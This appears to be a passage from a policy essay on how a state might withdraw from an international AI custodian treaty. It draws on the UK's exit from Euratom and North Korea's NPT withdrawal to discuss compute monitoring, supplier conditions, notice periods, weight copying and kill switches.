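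Intelligence agencies could find a large data centre fairly easily. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. A satellite can show that a site is consuming this much power, but not whether the chips are running an old model or training a forbidden one. Surveillance could therefore alert other states to a departing state's computing capacity, but would do little to reassure them about how it was being used.

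### What suppliers could do

The UK's nuclear suppliers attached conditions that gave it a reason to remain under inspection. The AI supply chain could support similar conditions. Forethought describes TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, a Dutch builder of chipmaking machines, as currently irreplaceable. The MIRI draft would normally forbid sales of AI chips to non-members. Forethought's 2026 proposal would exclude from all AI-related trade any country that trained the largest models without permission.

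These conditions would take longer to have an effect than in nuclear power, where reactors need regular supplies of fuel. A chip can keep working for years without help from its maker, and model weights need no new supplies. A state could stockpile chips before giving notice and then ignore the suppliers for some time.

As a possible remedy, Scher and colleagues mention building chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Such chips would be more like fuel, because their owner would depend on continued cooperation.

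Suppliers would also find it harder to trace what their conditions covered. Australia's rights follow its uranium by simple proportion. If a company used a custodian's model to produce training data for a new model, suppliers would have no agreed way to calculate what share of the new model their conditions applied to.

The country that leaves might also be a powerful supplier. The UK was mainly a customer for uranium and reactor technology, whereas the US is the leading AI developer and home to the main chip designer, Nvidia. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, but their own companies would lose a very large customer.

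Without such specific conditions, a leaver would mostly risk its reputation. Schmidt found, using data on all treaties registered with the UN, that a treaty's members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with a state in the seven years after that state left. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that investors lost confidence in leavers, but that the material costs of leaving economic organisations were limited on average. A government that thought it was close to a decisive lead in AI would probably accept losses of this size.

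### How much notice a leaver should give

The UK took over safeguards from Euratom 45 months after giving notice, and ONR needed much of that time to prepare. An orderly exit therefore seems to require years of notice and a trained national regulator.

Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawing from an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. A state outside the agreement that has been far behind could obtain enough chips for the largest permitted training run and begin to build a data centre. Members would then need time to leave and stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave them behind. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed.

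Most international organisations make members wait six months to a year before leaving, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, so the 12 months in the MIRI draft are at the top of that range. The British timetable of 45 months would be unrealistic for AI, because Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A law-abiding member could lose its entire lead while it waited, and a less scrupulous one would have a strong incentive to leave without notice.

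A short notice period also has a drawback, because the other members could use a longer one to bargain with the member that is leaving. In 2018 the US announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for itself and cancelled its withdrawal before the notice period ended. Four months would leave little time for such negotiations.

The UK needed so long largely because it had left most of the inspection work to Euratom. An AI custodian's members could avoid a similar delay by training national inspectors from the start and having them work alongside the custodian's own. The MIRI draft takes a small step in this direction by requiring each member to have an agency that polices banned research. Keeping two sets of inspectors would be expensive, as the UK found when it paid for both before the handover.

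A treaty could also end membership and inspection on different dates. A state might leave after four months but still have to admit the custodian's inspectors until its own regulator was ready. None of the three proposals includes such a rule, and it would work only if the departing state kept its word.

### What a custodian could not count

Nuclear accounting can detect theft because plutonium that someone removes is no longer in the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Suppose a custodian holds one copy of a model, and an official from a departing state secretly duplicates it. In the formula for material unaccounted for, the opening stock is 1 and there are no recorded receipts or shipments, so the book stock is 1. The closing stock is also 1, so the difference is zero even though the departing state now has the model.

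A clause requiring a departing state to return the weights would fail for the same reason, since the state could return every file and keep a copy. The custodian would have to prevent copying during the state's membership by encrypting the weights, restricting access and recording who opened each file. Some existing models are already outside the custodian's control. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above their proposed training limit, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using the ones with public weights.

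| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does taking it leave a gap?** | Yes | Yes | Not if the taker copies it |
| **Unit of account** | Kilogram or effective kilogram | H100-equivalent, proposed but not agreed | None |
| **Change over time** | Very slow | The same chips can train more capable models as methods improve | Commercial value falls quickly, but what the model can do remains |
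| **Misuse without moving it** | Difficult | Easy | Easy |

Chips are much more like plutonium than model weights are, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. They are also expensive, with 16 H100s costing about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find data centres with 10,000 chips or more, but might have difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100.

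Even so, inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium cans. Plutonium in a sealed can is not in use, but a chip can train a forbidden model while it sits in a declared facility with its seal intact. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first.

The limits would also need frequent revision, whereas nuclear regulators do not have to lower the effective kilogram every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three more years of this trend, those chips could produce an equally capable model with 1/27 of the computation, in about 27 days. The MIRI draft bans some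 AI research partly to prevent this.

The proposed unit, the H100-equivalent, measures how fast a set of chips can calculate, not how dangerous the resulting model will be. The proposals also differ on where danger begins. MAGIC and the MIRI draft set their main limits at 10²⁴ FLOP, while Forethought's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. When the UK left Euratom, the IAEA already had units, standard forms and an earlier British agreement to adapt, but a state leaving an AI custodian would have no comparable agency to turn to.

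### North Korea's withdrawal

The UK had good reasons to cooperate when it left Euratom. North Korea, by contrast, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue a weapons programme that the treaty prohibited. Although the treaty was not a custodian of North Korea's nuclear material, its other members relied on IAEA inspections in the country.

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production, but reversed its decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Article X of the treaty sets the notice period at three months, although Finke, who recounts both episodes, gives it as six. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the US still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.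 The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after a nuclear test in 2006, but they did not stop the programme.

The inference about location also holds for North Korea, whose material was on its own territory and where the dispute over its legal status did not prevent a test. The inference about inspection does not, because the IAEA could continue inspections in the UK only with the British government's agreement, and North Korea wanted to escape the agency's demands.

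A notice period can help even with a hostile state if it is still willing to bargain, as North Korea apparently was in 1993. A trained national regulator is of little use when the government that employs it wants to hide something. Suppliers' conditions fall somewhere between the two. They influenced the UK because it had valuable trade to lose, whereas North Korea accepted sanctions in order to have its weapons.

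International law offers only limited help against such a state. Helfer notes that a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. This would cover a state that copied a custodian's weights while still a member, but holding it responsible would not get the copy back.

To restrain a departing member that won't cooperate, the others would therefore need measures that work without its help, and these would have to be installed before anyone wanted to leave. Besides renewable licences, Scher and colleagues suggest that the US and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or that members could keep important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it, though their draft includes none of these measures.

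Such measures could also make a custodian harder to establish. A switch that can disable the chips of a state that leaves can also be used against a loyal member during an unrelated quarrel. Finke argues that states prefer agreements with a plausible way out and are more likely to break those that allow them too little sovereignty. A government that feared the switch might refuse to join, or join but keep some of its chips off the register.
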